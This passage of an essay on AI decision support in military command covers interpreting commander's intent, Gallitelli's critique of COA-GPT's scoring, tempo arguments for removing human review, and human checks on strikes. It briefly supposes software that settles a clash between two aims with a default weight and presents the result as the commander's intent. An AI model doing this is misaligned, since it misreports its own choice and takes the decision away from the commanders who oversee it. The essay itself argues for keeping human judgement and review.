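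There are still good reasons to leave decisions to subordinates. An enemy can jam the network, and the crew near the farmhouse may know something the division doesn't. But batteries can't manage airspace entirely on their own, because a battery can't see the helicopter approaching from the next sector. The higher headquarters could sensibly send safe paths and time slots, and let the battery choose when and how to fire within them. The same software could instead send one path and one firing time. The commander would have to decide which of these it sends, preferably before the battle.

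### Can software follow an intent?

Colonel John Boyd, an American theorist of decision-making in war, thought the German command system worked because of "what's unstated". Superiors and subordinates understood each other well enough to leave most things unsaid, but software has to acquire that understanding.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, state that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. Nichols disagrees. He runs dozens of AI agents in his basement that buy underpriced computer hardware, and says they learned to follow his intent after he first failed to express it and then refined it. He admits that battle is different. A bad purchase costs him only money, and he has had since 2023 to correct his instructions.

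Part of the disagreement may be about what interpreting intent means. A model may interpret every word of "Stop the rockets reaching the town and keep the bridge under watch" correctly, but still have no basis for choosing between the two aims if the only available drone can't do both. A lieutenant would have to guess or ask, and the software would likewise need to assume a priority or request one. The danger is that it resolves the conflict with a default weight and presents the result as the commander's intent. It should prompt the commander to choose which aim comes first, or at least display the assumption it made. More capable models may get better at finding such conflicts, but the commander still has to settle them.

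### Gallitelli's critique

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, fears that AI planning will revive a mistake from the Vietnam War, when US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara relied heavily on numbers, including counts of enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals were a poor guide to the enemy's will to fight. According to a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

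He sees a similar flaw in the tests of COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planning assistant, whose scoring left out morale, civilian opinion and the wider purpose of the battle. The tests also assumed that the position of every unit was known, but the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered uncertainty central to war, along with friction, the countless small things that go wrong. Gallitelli warns that a plan could be perfect in the simulation but fail in a real battle.

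The critique of the scoring is sound, but it applies more to the researchers' test than to COA-GPT, which a commander could use without adopting its score. Gallitelli also warns of overfitting, in which a program learns its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. He illustrates this with an invented table of prices rather than results from COA-GPT, and acknowledges that COA-GPT needs no special training for each scenario. He also doesn't show that human plans survive friction better, and the human expert in the original test played the same simplified game.

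His proposals are more useful than a rejection would be. He wants plans to come with estimates of uncertainty, software that replans as events change, and live exercises in which both sides use AI. He also grants that software can offer a far wider choice of plans than a staff can. He sees the danger mainly in how people use the results. An officer who picks the highest-scoring plan without asking what the score omits has left the judgement to whoever designed the score.

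### If the enemy delegates more

Supporters of faster automation argue that an opponent who lets machines decide will act first, so everyone else must do the same. Farnell and Coffey write that no amount of advanced weaponry will save a force whose enemy has better and faster information. This is partly true, since a launcher may leave while people are still deciding.

But removing human review may gain very little. If software cuts airspace clearance from 45 minutes to five, adding two minutes of review still leaves the process more than six times as fast as it was. An opponent who skips review may also be quicker to hit decoys by mistake. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* stresses that making sense of the situation was the central step in the theory of Boyd, who is famous for urging forces to act faster than the enemy. It also argues that others must still obey the law when an enemy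 ignores it. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgement causes delay, but consider the delay worthwhile because it allows better discernment.

The tempo argument is strongest where enemy action or physical limits set the deadline, but many other deadlines come from a headquarters' own schedule. The examples and suggested roles below are illustrative.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Role for people |
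|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Its flight time, often seconds | Set strict limits beforehand, supervise and stop errors if possible |
| Warn a helicopter about a rocket | The rocket's flight | Let the warning go automatically |
| Strike a launcher that is about to fire | The enemy, within minutes | Make one quick check for civilians, prepared in advance |
| Strike a parked launcher whose crew is asleep | Mostly the headquarters | Look again and consider other plans |
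| Plan tomorrow's air strikes | The headquarters | Recheck old targets and question the priorities |

Similarly, Gallitelli would let software act under a human veto in missile defence, but would require direct human control in places such as cities, where mistakes are more likely. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, though only within narrow limits that people set in advance. That precedent is hard to apply to a strike on a building, where the relevant facts are much harder to specify beforehand.

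For deliberate strikes, Talbert suggests that the person who finds a target should not be the one who approves the attack. He would also have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the software's confidence score, and have the approver state in one sentence why the target qualifies now. He cites no trial of these steps and concedes that they take time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality. Even so, an officer who can't explain why the target qualifies has a reason to withhold approval.

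Faster software can also give people more time to judge. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a chance to revisit the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes. A headquarters could use the hours it saves to approve more targets. It could also start planning later, with newer intelligence, and spend some of those hours checking whether the file on a listed building is still accurate.
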